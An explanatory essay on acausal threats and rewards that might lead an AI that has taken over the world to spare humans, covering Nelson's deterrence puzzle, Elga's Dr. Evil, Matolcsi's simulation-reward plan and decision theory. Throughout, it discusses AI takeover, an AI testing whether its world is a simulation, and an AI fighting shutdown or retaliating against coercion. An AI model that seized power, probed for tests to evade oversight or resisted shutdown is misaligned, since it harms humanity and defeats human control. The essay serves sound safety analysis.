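# Acausal Threats and Acausal Rewards as Incentives for an AI to Spare Humans

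## How a distant agent could give an AI a reason to spare humans

Acausal threats and acausal rewards are two incentives that might lead an AI with its own goals to leave humans alive after it has escaped their control and taken over the world. The idea belongs to both decision theory, the study of rational choice, and AI safety. The incentives would come from agents the AI can never meet, such as a human civilisation that kept control of its AI in another possible world, or whoever may be running the AI's own world as a simulation. An acausal reward is a benefit that a distant agent gives to the AI, or to the AI's goals, if and only if the AI spares its creators. An acausal threat is a harm that the distant agent would impose, to its own detriment, if and only if the AI does not spare them.

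People look to distant agents for incentives because humans would have little to bargain with after a takeover. The AI could already take whatever they might offer, and they would have no force left to punish it. Thompson (2025), however, argues that an acquisitive superintelligence would often have ordinary reasons not to destroy humanity. If several such AIs compete, people can flee from one to another. A single AI with a lasting claim on what people produce does better by ruling them as a rational autocrat than by ravaging them. Even an AI with no long-term stake may prefer trade to theft, because people can withhold their future output. But these reasons seem to depend on human output being worth something to the AI. Writers have proposed acausal incentives for the case where it isn't, because the AI's machines do everything better and it could use the land that humans live on.

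### Simulation and trade

Acausal influence means that one agent affects another's choice without any signal passing between them, because each reasons about what the other would do. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the analogy of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither acts on the other, but anyone who sees one show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 can be fairly sure the other will show the same answer to the same sum. An agent and an accurate prediction of that agent are related in much the same way.

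A distant agent could give an AI a reason to spare humans by using simulations. Suppose that a successful civilisation, which we can call a simulator, builds artificial worlds in which a copy of the AI takes over, then responds to what the copy does with the humans there. If the artificial world is realistic enough, an AI that has just seized power cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. The AI may know everything about what exists and still not know which of several indistinguishable situations it is in.

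AIs are unusually open to doubt about whether they are in a simulation, because anyone who holds an AI's program can run it again in surroundings of their choosing. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) analyses how this doubt affects a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Before choosing, the two agents watch a simulation of their own encounter. A single simulation changes nothing, because an agent that has watched one knows it is in reality and defects. But suppose the simulated agents also watch a simulation before choosing, and so do the agents inside that one, with a small chance (say 1%) at each step that the device refuses to start another. Almost every instance of an agent is then inside a simulation, where defecting earns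 nothing and may lead the opponent to defect in the real game, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. This requires the agent to remain uncertain whatever it observes, which would be hard to achieve with a superintelligence.

The other way is trade between possible worlds, which does not require the AI to doubt where it is. *Acausal trade*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes two agents that cannot interact, perhaps because they are too far apart for light to travel between them or because they live in separate branches of a quantum multiverse. They cannot rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. Each cooperates because it knows that the other can somehow predict its behaviour. An introductory post, also titled *Acausal trade*, simplifies this to agents in separate rooms. Each agent exists only with some probability and acts only in its own room, but may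 give up some of what it wants there to benefit agents in other rooms. In a trade with an AI, humans who kept control in one world would spend some resources on the AI's goals (paperclips, in the stock example), provided that the AI would leave humans something in the world where it took control.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, considers simulation and acausal trade basically the same thing, and finds simulation easier to think about clearly. A calculation below confirms that their payoffs match. But they require different reasoning from the AI, and explaining the difference requires two puzzles from decision theory.

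### Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent may take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise, she left it empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the prediction was, yet people who take only the opaque box nearly always find the million. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

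*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a stranger case. Omega, a perfectly honest being who can predict what anyone would do, tosses a fair coin. It comes up tails, and Omega asks a person for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given the person $10,000, but only if they would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, which is half of $10,000 minus half of $100. After the coin lands tails, paying only loses $100. An AI that knows it has won is in the same position when it considers a trade with humans in another world. The planet it leaves to its creators corresponds to the $100, and the resources its goals receive in the other world correspond to the $10,000, which it will never see.

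An agent that follows causal decision theory judges an act by its effects, while one that follows evidential decision theory judges it by what would probably be true given that the agent acts that way. Logical decision theory is a newer family of theories that includes functional and updateless decision theory. Under these theories, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations, even if those observations now favour another act.

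| Situation | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| AI unsure whether it is in a simulation | Can have reason to spare | Can have reason to spare | Can have reason to spare |
| AI sure it is in the real world | No reason to spare | Depends on whether the other world exists | Can have reason to spare |

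The verdicts on counterfactual mugging come from the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, which adds that timeless decision theory, an early logical decision theory, gives no clear answer.

The AI in the third row, which may be in a simulation, has a reason to care about the simulator even if it reasons only causally. If it is the simulated copy, sparing the humans causes the reward in the ordinary way, because the simulator is watching and will reward it. This motive lasts only as long as the AI is unsure whether it is in a simulation, so Matolcsi asks it to bind itself to leave humans alone before it becomes clever enough to find out.

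Once the AI is certain that it is in the real world, a distant agent can give it a reason to spare humans only through acausal trade. A causal reasoner would not take part in such a trade. An evidential reasoner may take part if it believes that the other world exists alongside its own, since sparing the humans is then evidence that an agent there predicted this choice and rewarded it. If the other world only might have existed, the choice can't be evidence of anything happening there. An updateless reasoner can trade in both cases.

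Philosophers have not settled which theory is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, defenders of causal decision theory answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They can grant that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand and still hold that taking one box is a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what people choose, not to how they reach the choice, and that a theory that implies its followers should stop using it is a poor candidate for the correct one. They also concede that their own theory has a large gap. It requires the agent to work out what else would differ if its decision procedure gave a different output, and nobody has a general method for doing so. Trade between possible worlds therefore rests on a more contested view of rationality than simulation does.

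Nor does anyone know how a powerful AI would reason, though today's language models give a few hints. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* records an informal survey in which all the leading models favoured taking one box in Newcomb's problem, perhaps because that answer is common in their training text. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* shows that further training can push the other way. In that experiment, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, and the training method strengthened whichever answers scored above their batch's average. Within a batch, a copy that defects outscores the copies that cooperate, so the method strengthened the causal reasoning behind defection. Researchers can now track such leanings more systematically with DTBench, a set of 537 questions from Redwood Research, an AI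 safety organisation. Epoch AI reports that 130 of them probe a model's attitudes and the rest have objectively correct answers. A model's quiz answers are weak evidence about what an AI would do with a planet at stake, and the Kimi result suggests that its leaning may depend on details of training that nobody chose with this question in mind.

### Rewards and penalties in one model

A small model allows a direct comparison of the two incentives. Let q be the weight the AI gives to situations in which a simulator responds to its actions, and 1 − q the weight it gives to the real world, where nobody responds. Let c be the AI's loss from sparing humans in the real world, R the reward and L the penalty. The table gives the AI's gains and losses relative to killing the humans when there is no simulator. In this model, the AI places no value on planets inside a simulation, much as Kovarik and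 colleagues assume that their agents care only about the real game.

| | Simulator responds (weight q) | Real world (weight 1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on offer, AI spares | +R | −c |
| Reward on offer, AI kills | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty in prospect, AI spares | 0 | −c |
| Penalty in prospect, AI kills | −L | 0 |

Under a reward, sparing is worth qR − (1 − q)c and killing is worth nothing, so the AI spares if

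qR > (1 − q)c.

Under a penalty, killing costs the AI qL and sparing costs it (1 − q)c, so it spares if

qL > (1 − q)c.

In Matolcsi's example, the AI gives up one planet (c = 1) if it is in the real world and gains ten (R = 10) if it is in a simulation. It therefore spares the humans whenever q, its probability of being in a simulation, is above 1/11, or about 9%. A penalty worth ten planets for not sparing them gives the same threshold. The threshold is low because the AI keeps the rest of the reachable universe whether or not it spares the humans, so only the one planet counts against sparing them.

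Simulators can raise q by running more simulations. Suppose that humans keep control of their AI in one world out of a hundred, and that each success runs ten simulated takeovers. There are ten simulated takeovers for every 99 real ones, so an AI that thinks it is equally likely to be in any of them assigns q = 10/109, just over the threshold. (How to divide belief among indistinguishable copies is disputed.) The trade version has no copies to count. The AI weighs one world in which humans succeeded against 99 in which it took over, and the humans must offer its goals more than 99 planets to make up for the 99 it leaves behind. In the simulation version, ten copies at ten planets each come to 100. The required total is the same either way, which supports Matolcsi's view that the two are the same bargain described differently.

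The model's simplifications could move the threshold in either direction. Some simulators might reward killing humans, which would offset the rewards for sparing them. A commenter on Nesov's post made a similar point by imagining No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused to pay Omega, so that whether to pay Omega depends on which of the two one is more likely to meet. Matolcsi allows for simulators who reward killing but thinks that the descendants of a successful humanity are the most likely to simulate this moment in history. Sparing humans could also mean giving up more than one planet, if leaving Earth habitable slows the AI's expansion.

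The threshold of 1/11 is probably too high for some AIs, because it treats every planet as equally valuable. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, discusses AIs that value each further unit of resources less than the one before, so they would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100. Losing one planet would matter little to such an AI if it had conquered the universe, but gaining ten would matter a great deal to a simulated copy that otherwise owns nothing. The AI might therefore spare humans at a q far below 1/11.

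### Where the two incentives part

If q is one half, a reward of ten planets makes sparing humans worth 4.5 planets to the AI and killing them worth 0. A penalty of ten planets makes sparing worth −0.5 and killing −5. The gap is 4.5 planets in both cases, so the two incentives are equally strong for an AI that treats the simulator's behaviour as a fixed feature of its surroundings. Rolf Nelson, whose 2007 message-board post is the earliest version that Matolcsi knows of, thought in terms of deterrence, and Matolcsi thinks in terms of payment, but by this calculation either should work.

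But the simulators' behaviour need not be fixed, because they decide what to build partly by predicting how the AI would respond. The AI can therefore consider what they would do if they knew it would refuse such incentives. Simulators who expect it to ignore rewards will keep their planets, and the AI will miss a bargain it would have welcomed. But simulators have little reason to put resources into penalties they expect it to ignore, so being known to refuse those rids the AI of a danger.

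Yudkowsky and Soares show the effect with a blackmailer who holds information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000, and she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Causal and evidential reasoners pay once the program is running, so she blackmails them. An agent that follows functional decision theory would refuse even then, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never starts the program. A blackmailer who sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer will occasionally start it. The agent still refuses if such mistakes happen less than about once in a thousand times, because a rare loss of $1,000,000 then costs it less on average than paying $1,000 every time. The reasoning that makes an agent willing to pay Omega its $100 is therefore similar to the reasoning that makes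 it refuse a blackmailer. An AI that thinks this way could be the most receptive to acausal rewards and the least receptive to acausal threats, while a causal reasoner unsure whether it is real would respond to both in the same way.

All this assumes that the AI can tell a reward from a threat. Kovarik and colleagues point out that the strategy that sustains cooperation in their nested simulations can also be used for extortion. Under this strategy, an agent cooperates until the other side departs from the agreed pattern, then defects. One agent could require the other to accept being cheated whenever the number of simulations it has watched is divisible by ten, and enforce that pattern in the same way.

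## The case for penalties: deterring an AI that might be in a simulation

Nelson developed the idea of deterring a rogue AI in a series of blog posts from 2007, including *Adam Elga on deterrence*. In the version for general readers, people have no power over an AI and want to persuade it to let them live. They might succeed by convincing the AI that it may be in a simulated world, that a powerful friend of theirs controls the simulation, and that the friend will reward the AI if it is nice to them and punish it if it is mean. Nelson called this the AI deterrence problem, although it involves rewards as well as punishments.

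Nelson admitted that no human would accept this reasoning. People read that they might be living in a simulation and carry on as before. But an AI might not share their reasons for ignoring the possibility. As Kovarik and colleagues point out, a person who learned they were in a simulation would have to rethink their whole picture of the world, and still wouldn't know who was running it or why. An AI could know all along that people simulate AIs like it, so learning it was in a simulation would change only its view of where it was.

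### The coin puzzle

Nelson's technical version is a puzzle about two people, Alice and Bob, who each offer to build a friendly AI. Alice is a super-genius who will succeed, while Bob will build an unfriendly AI by mistake, but nobody can tell which of them is the super-genius until it is too late. The puzzle is how to do better than choosing between them by coin toss, which gives even odds of disaster.

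Bob's AI would be a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers the programs that could be generating its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and acts to maximise a reward signal. Once in power, Bob's AI could trick people into building robots that hold down its reward button, then jail or kill anyone who might interfere. Nelson gives this outcome a value of 1 to the AI. Alternatively, it could build the robots but leave people free to live as they like wherever that poses no substantial risk to it. Nelson calls this outcome "grudgingly friendly" and values it at 0.999.

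Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will build the AI that Bob would have built, feed that AI the observations it would have had if Bob had won, and shut it off unless it leaves people free. Bob's AI will therefore exist whoever wins, and it will have the same inputs either way, so it can't tell who won.

| | Alice won (the AI is in her simulation) | Bob won (the AI is in the real world) |
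|---|---|---|
| AI leaves people free | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| AI takes everything | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the probability the AI gives to Alice having won. Leaving people free is worth 0.999 either way. Taking everything is worth 1 − p on average, because the AI gets 1 if Bob won and nothing if Alice won. The AI therefore leaves people free if 0.999 > 1 − p, which is to say if

p > 0.001.

So a chance of just over one in a thousand of being in Alice's simulation is enough to deter the AI. This threshold is lower than the 1/11 in Matolcsi's example because the AI stands to lose 999 times as much in the simulation as it gives up by sparing people, while the reward in Matolcsi's example was only ten times what the AI gave up.

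The penalty deters the AI only if it thinks the simulation is likely enough. AIXI halves the weight of a hypothesis for each extra bit its program needs. The programs for "Alice won" and "Bob won" describe the same world up to the toss, and the toss favours neither. They differ mainly in how they identify the AI in question, which might be the first powerful AI built if Bob won and the second if Alice won. Ten extra bits would divide a hypothesis's weight by 1,024, so the program for "Alice won" could be almost ten bits longer than the other and the AI would still leave people free. If the difference is within that limit, the chance of some kind of friendly outcome rises from a half to nearly one.

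The result depends on Bob's AI being able to predict what Alice's AI would do. Bob's AI treats any scenario it can't compute as one in which it never receives another reward. If Alice's AI were too complex to predict, Bob's AI would expect no further reward in the worlds where Alice won, whatever it did, and would behave as though Bob had won. Nelson notes that an AI whose rewards ran from −1 to 0 would instead seek out scenarios it couldn't compute, because it would expect the best possible reward there. An arbitrary choice of reward scale could therefore determine whether deterrence works.

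Alice also can't deter an AI that never considers that it might be in a simulation. But its makers could test that AI in a simulated world before releasing it, and it would show its intentions there. Nelson saw a kind of symmetry between deterrence and testing, with some AIs in between that might be vulnerable to both or to neither.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The philosopher Adam Elga had already described a similar threat in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), with a supervillain in place of the AI. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone. The force tells him that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the base, and that Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from his own, down to reading this message. The force will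 treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't.

Elga argues that even if Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to a duplicate, he can't be sure he isn't the duplicate, since Dup also remembers growing up as Dr. Evil. Elga defends the principle that someone who knows several people in their world are in states indistinguishable from their own should think they are equally likely to be any of them. Dr. Evil should therefore give himself a 50% chance of being Dup and surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

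To argue for equal odds, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and no effect on the duplication. On waking, Al knows neither who he is nor how the coin fell. Elga makes three claims about what he should believe:

- P(heads) = 10%
- P(heads, given that he is Al) = 10%
- P(heads, given that either it was heads and he is Al, or it was tails and he is the duplicate) = 10%

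The last two claims differ only in that the second replaces "tails and Al" with "tails and the duplicate". Since the probability of heads is the same in both, the two tails possibilities must be equally likely. Combined with the first claim, this makes the two heads possibilities equally likely as well, so Al should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as to be Al.

The last claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a case in which only Al wakes up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes up if it lands tails. Al knew the night before that somebody would wake with his memories however the coin landed. Whoever wakes therefore can't conclude from remembering being Al that it landed heads. He has learned nothing about the coin and should still think the chance of heads is 10%.

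Other philosophers have attacked the principle. Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, argues that it confuses risk with uncertainty (roughly, known odds with unknown ones), and that such principles tend to lead to incoherent views in paradoxical cases. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) consider the argument circular, because only someone who already accepted indifference could justify the controversial claim.

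These criticisms would matter more if deterrence needed equal odds, but at Nelson's payoffs, one in a thousand is enough. A bigger problem is that Elga's principle applies only to copies that exist in the same world. Elga calls it absurd to extend the principle to other possible worlds, since we would then have to think it as likely that we are brains in vats as that we are not. Dr. Evil knows that Dup exists. In the coin puzzle, only one of the two AIs ever exists, and the AI has to rely on the odds of the toss. An AI that had really taken over would not even have a toss to go by. It would have to estimate how likely people were to keep control of their AI and then bother to simulate this one. (If both outcomes are real, as they might be in a quantum multiverse, then perhaps Elga's principle applies after all.)

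In *Message to Any Future AI*, an essay addressed to AIs, Turchin (2021) estimates a 50% chance that the AI is in a simulation, a 10% chance that such a simulation is testing its behaviour, and a 10% chance that the test concerns how it treats its creators. Multiplied together, these come to 0.5%, five times Nelson's threshold. The figures are guesses, and halving all three would put the result below the threshold. But Turchin also thinks that looking after humanity would take less than a millionth of the AI's resources. If so, and if the AI values resources in proportion to their quantity, a far smaller probability would be enough.

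Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion that Dr. Evil should surrender. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, all in states matching his own and all facing torture if they surrendered. On reading the message, he would conclude that he was probably one of those brains and refuse. The force could have prevented this by making thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil could have made millions. Elga disliked the thought that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race". A rogue AI could enter one too. Nelson's first list of possible failures, *Things that could go wrong* (2007), includes an AI that reasons evidentially and makes many simulated copies of itself. Nelson also suspected that Elga would not surrender if he really received such a message.

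### Which goals make an AI deterrable

Penalties are attractive partly because they seem to require fewer resources than rewards. Matolcsi's simulators have to give away ten planets, while Alice's AI only has to switch something off. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) compares an AI's belief in such simulators to belief in an off-switch that it can't stop anyone from pressing. Such a switch would be valuable after a takeover, when the AI has presumably disabled all the ordinary ones. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls the general idea "anthropic capture". According to *Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading group on the book, Bostrom classes it with methods such as confining an AI or setting tripwires for it.

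But shutting off a copy that takes everything is a penalty only if a well-behaved copy gets to keep running, so the simulators must use resources to keep giving well-behaved copies something they value. (Torture would avoid this need, but it requires an AI that can suffer and simulators willing to make it suffer.) How much the simulators must provide depends on what the AI wants.

The AI in Nelson's original post to the SL4 mailing list wants only to work out a certain calculation to 400 decimal places. This is a bounded goal. Once the AI has its answer, more resources are no use to it, so converting the Earth into computers gains it only a faster or surer result. The simulators can give a well-behaved copy everything it wants by letting it finish, and can take all of that away by shutting it off. Suppose instead that the AI wants as many planets as possible and doesn't count simulated ones.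 Shutting off a copy of this AI deprives it only of whatever real planets the simulators would otherwise have given it, so they still have to offer it real planets. *Achilles Heels* reports the suggestion that, for similar reasons, an AI would be easier to influence if it had a "satiable" objective, one that it could almost completely achieve.

An AI that cares about its own survival could also be deterred by the threat that the simulation will end. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes giving AIs a worldview called Simulation Theology, in which the world is a simulation whose value lies in the training of humanity. Harming humanity would undermine that purpose and make whoever runs the simulation more likely to end it, which would end the AI too. An AI with such a strong wish to survive might fight any human who tried to turn it off. The proposal tries to avoid this by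 making the end of the whole simulation the thing to fear. Shutting down a single AI doesn't end the simulation, so the worldview gives the AI no reason to resist. But the deterrent is only as strong as the AI's belief in the worldview, and a superintelligence might well notice that people had taught it this worldview to control it.

Penalties seem unable to deter AIs with certain goals. When LessWrong readers discussed Nelson's proposal in 2010, one objected that an AI built to make paperclips might not count simulated ones. Such an AI would reason that if it is in the real world, it should destroy the humans, and if it is in a simulation, nothing it does will affect the number of paperclips. It would therefore act as though it were in the real world, however likely it thought a simulation was. Another reader accepted this and replied that the method needs an AI with a satiable goal, such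 as a finite calculation. A calculation also has the advantage that it still counts as completed if the AI does it in a simulation. The threat in Elga's story has the same limitation. It works on Dr. Evil because he minds being tortured. If he cared only about destroying the Earth, he would launch his bomb, since surrendering achieves nothing if he is Dup and ruins his plan if he isn't.

Donald Hobson put the same objection to Turchin, who had several answers. One is that other AIs, or aliens, might be watching the AI in the real world and would trust it less if it killed its creators. A better one is that developers may test an AI in a simulation before they release a copy of it. An AI that fails the test will never act in the real world, so even an AI that cares only about real paperclips has a reason to pass. This answer supports testing before release more than it supports Alice's threat.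 She runs her simulation after the danger has passed and does not intend to release the AI, so good behaviour there would not produce any real paperclips. She could promise to make some in her own world if the AI spares people, but then she would be offering it a trade. Some participants in the 2010 discussion had already begun to recast the proposal that way.

### Too many AIs to simulate

Another objection in the same discussion was that nobody could promise to simulate every AI that might take over, because there are too many things an AI might want. The reply was that nobody would need to, because the simulators could choose at random among the AIs that people might have built, leaving each of them unsure whether it was real. The objector answered that the chance of anyone having simulated a particular AI would always be low, since even AIs that want only to calculate something could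 have many different goals. One might want large prime numbers, another the digits of pi, and another some constant that matters to a single mathematician.

But the number of possible goals seems to cancel out. Suppose that there are a million equally likely kinds of rogue AI, and that people are as likely to keep control as to lose it. Each kind has one chance in a million of being the AI that takes over if people lose control, and the same chance of being simulated if people keep control and simulate one rogue AI chosen at random. An AI with a peculiar goal is therefore as likely to exist in a simulation as in reality, so it should put p at one half. The simulators still need a good idea of which AIs people might have built by mistake, because an AI of a kind they overlooked would have nothing to fear from them.

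The discussion also covered whether the AI could detect the simulation. If simulating a world in detail takes enormous resources, an AI might conclude that nobody would have done it. One answer was that the simulation could be cruder than reality, because an AI inside it has no experience of reality to compare it with. In the comments on *Things that could go wrong*, Nelson passed on a harder problem from a correspondent. The AI might deliberately use more and more computing power to test whether its world had a limit, and the simulators might be unable to deter it or fake the results.

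### What Nelson thought could go wrong

Nelson never thought deterrence was likely to work. *Things that could go wrong* describes it as a possible last line of defence with a small but not negligible chance of success, which may be worth attempting because so much is at stake. Deterrence could fail if the AI destroyed the world before it considered whether it was in a simulation, or if its makers, convinced that their own world was real, had programmed that conviction into it. Michael Vassar added in a comment that the AI might have reason to think it was in some other kind of simulation, where friendly behaviour was not the best policy, and that a small chance of an infinite payoff in the real world could lead it to act as if its world were real.

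The updated list, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), focuses more on the simulators. They might find that simulating unfriendly AIs takes too many resources, or have ethical rules against creating such minds. They might fear that one would escape and cause the catastrophe they had avoided. Or they might not bother, even if people had promised beforehand to run the simulations.

Even if the simulations existed, the AI might ignore them. Nelson now thought that the version of AIXI in the coin puzzle might not be able to handle worlds that contain computers as powerful as itself. Alice's simulation would be such a world, so the AI in Nelson's example might be impossible to deter. The list also includes an AI that values resources in proportion to its share of the cosmos. If even a tiny change to its plans carried some minimum loss or risk, what people could give its simulated copy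 might not make up for the change they wanted. This is a problem with rewards more than with punishments, and it would apply equally to an offer of planets.

Nelson also considered an AI that regards this deterrence as "coercion" and has a policy of ignoring it or retaliating. The 2007 list included an AI whose goal was never to be manipulated, "neither through rewards nor punishments", which would presumably refuse Matolcsi's planets as well. An AI that objects only to coercion could still accept them. It might have rewritten itself in advance so that threats could not influence it. If it ignored the threat, the people in its power would be no worse off than if nobody had made one, but they might be worse off if it retaliated.

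## The case for rewards: paying AIs that spare their creators

By 2010, LessWrong readers were discussing a version of Nelson's idea without threats. One of them summarised it as cooperation between the rogue AI and the friendly AI, and presumably among many other rogue and friendly AIs, all simulating one another. Neither side gained by committing first. Another participant imagined an ambassador from a world where people had kept control. The rogue AI would agree to spare people in its own world, even though this would set back its calculation somewhat, if people in the ambassador's world ran the calculation for the copy of the AI they had defeated. The AI would only have to find the offer credible and care about what happened in the other world.

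In the LessWrong discussion *Open Thread June 2010, Part 3* (2010), Nesov described the same exchange as a counterfactual mugging in which Omega is the friendly AI that people could have built but didn't. Even an AI that didn't care about people could therefore benefit from treating them well.

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, asked how traders could find each other among so many possible worlds. Nesov answered that an agent need not know exactly whom it is trading with, just as people act for the future without knowing which future will come about. Nesov later called the analogy a bad one and stopped believing that such trade was probably feasible, but still thought it possible in theory.

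### Matolcsi's proposal

Matolcsi had heard parts of the argument from various people but never found it written up as a concrete plan. In worlds where people keep control of a superintelligent AI and settle a large part of the universe, the plan is for them to use a small fraction of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations must be good enough to fool an AI that can take over the world but hasn't had time to build much smarter successors. If computer simulations can't do this, the simulators can set aside real planets, surround them with fake stars, and wait for life there to evolve and build AI.

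When a rogue AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators check whether it does three things:

- It prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, but otherwise does people no harm.
- It rewrites its own code so that it will never harm them, before it becomes much cleverer or better informed.
- It lets them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, intervening only to stop them from wiping themselves out.

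If the AI does all this, the simulators ask their own superintelligent AIs whether the commitment will last. They then reveal themselves and give the AI ten planets in the real universe. It may use the planets as it likes within limits, such as not torturing anyone. If the AI breaks the rules, the simulators stop it, and it can expect at most a server to run on.

The AI has to commit early to sparing humans because its doubt about whether it is in a simulation will fade. As it spreads through space, it becomes less plausible that anyone would simulate so large a world.

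The simulators therefore count any serious attempt to find out as a breach. The AI may not first build successors clever enough to see through the simulation, or start colonising space on a large scale. It also may not run computations to strain the simulators' computers, the problem Nelson's correspondent raised. The AI could find it hard to rewrite itself reliably, since it would have to solve a problem its makers failed to solve. But Matolcsi allows it as much time as it needs, and thinks the AI would be wise to solve that problem anyway before building smarter successors.

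The post also lists what Matolcsi would pay for, partly so that a future AI could read it and learn what simulators might want.

| What the AI does | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Leaves people alone | 10 planets, minus a deduction for those it killed while taking over |
| Also improves the Earth in ways that the simulators approve of and the inhabitants don't really mind | 10 more planets |
| Permanently leaves some human population alive and free | 2 planets |
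| Kills everyone physically but runs conscious copies of them in a virtual world | 2 planets |
| Breaks the rules | At most a server |

The requests are modest because Nate Soares had argued in an earlier essay that people could not get what they really wanted from such a bargain, since nobody knows how to specify it to an AI. Matolcsi replies that the AI only has to predict what would earn a reward, as it already did in training, and doesn't have to work out what an ideal future would be. It is fairly easy to predict that leaving people alone would earn a reward.

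### Why it is an offer and not a threat

Matolcsi objects to threats mainly on moral grounds. It is wrong to create what another agent least wants in order to put pressure on it, and worse if that agent can suffer. A clever AI might also refuse to give in. So the simulators should make every AI they create better off for having existed, including those that break the rules. The server serves this purpose. It is partly a kindness and partly a way to keep the AI from classing the bargain as a threat. (For AIs that mainly want to survive, Matolcsi would make the chance of survival depend on how well they behave, which is closer to a penalty.)

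A paperclip maximiser then benefits from the simulations, because without them the copies that never took over a real world would have no planets. Alice, by contrast, switches off the copy that takes everything, and Nelson's puzzle doesn't address whether that copy would rather she had never run it.

But the commitment to treat simulated AIs well could also help an AI work out that it is not in a simulation. Suppose people accidentally build an AI that is constantly miserable but still wants to live so that it can make paperclips. It could reason that humane simulators would never create such a mind, conclude that its world is real, and kill everyone. It could not rule out a simulation this way if simulators were willing to be cruel. Matolcsi thinks such an AI is unlikely and would accept the risk rather than create miserable minds.

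### How both sides can gain

The exchange can benefit both sides only if they value resources differently. A paperclip maximiser gets as much from its billionth planet as from its first. Most people, however, would probably mind losing the Earth and everyone on it far more than having ten fewer planets in a universe full of them.

To see when both sides would accept, let p be the share of worlds in which humans keep control, r the resources they give the AI there, and c what the AI leaves them in each of the other worlds. An AI that values all resources equally accepts if

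pr > (1 − p)c.

Let u(x) be the value to humans of having resources x in a world, and T the total they have if they keep control. They gain from the exchange if

(1 − p)[u(c) − u(0)] > p[u(T) − u(T − r)].

If humans also value all resources equally, this becomes (1 − p)c > pr, the opposite of the AI's condition, so no exchange can benefit both. But suppose that having only the Earth is worth 1% as much to humans as having a billion planets. With diminishing returns, the last ten of the billion are worth at most one hundred-millionth of the total. If humans keep control in half of all worlds, they gain at least a million times as much from the exchange as they lose, and the AI receives ten planets for every one it gives up.

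Carl Shulman had raised the question of diminishing returns in *Open Thread June 2010, Part 3*, asking whether controlling all of the reachable universe would be a hundred times better than controlling 1% of it. He classed Nelson's scheme as acausal trade and suggested that people might get most of what they wanted from a small share. Wei Dai replied that a larger share would also let people get more through trade, and that diminishing returns shouldn't apply across possible worlds. The formula above is consistent with the second point, because it values each world separately and weights it by its probability. If having plenty in one world made people care less about what they had in another, those who kept control would have little reason to give up resources for an Earth elsewhere.

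Matolcsi accepts that the exchange is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who thinks twice the resources can produce twice the good. The exchange appeals to people who also give weight to ordinary moral feelings, such as not wanting their friends and their friends' children to die. Soares goes further and guesses that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, much as two people have more fun in one room than alone in separate rooms. If so, moving resources from a world with plenty to a world with almost none destroys value.

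Matolcsi answers that not everyone has to agree. Many people think saving the Earth would be worth a few planets, and they could give those planets from their own share. This seems a good answer if individuals in the future can spend resources as they wish and if those people still care once they are safe. It would be less convincing if the trade required a large part of the universe, which would be more than a small group could give.

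### What the simulators can afford to ask for

Soares argues that simulators can't get half a universe from an AI by giving its copies less than half a universe, because the AI agrees only if it gains more in the worlds humans control than it gives up in the others. If humans keep control in half of all worlds, they have to give more than they ask for. If they keep control in only one world in ten, they would have to give more than 4.5 universes there to get half a universe in each of the other nine. They also can't wait for the AI to hand over part of its universe and then run the simulations there, because they would have to give back more than they received.

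Matolcsi agrees with all of this, so he asks for only one planet and has humans compensate the AI in the worlds where they kept control. The word "bamboozle" in the title is a joke at the proposal's expense, because Soares had used it for attempts to trick an AI with simulations, while Matolcsi's plan relies on giving the AI more than it gives up.

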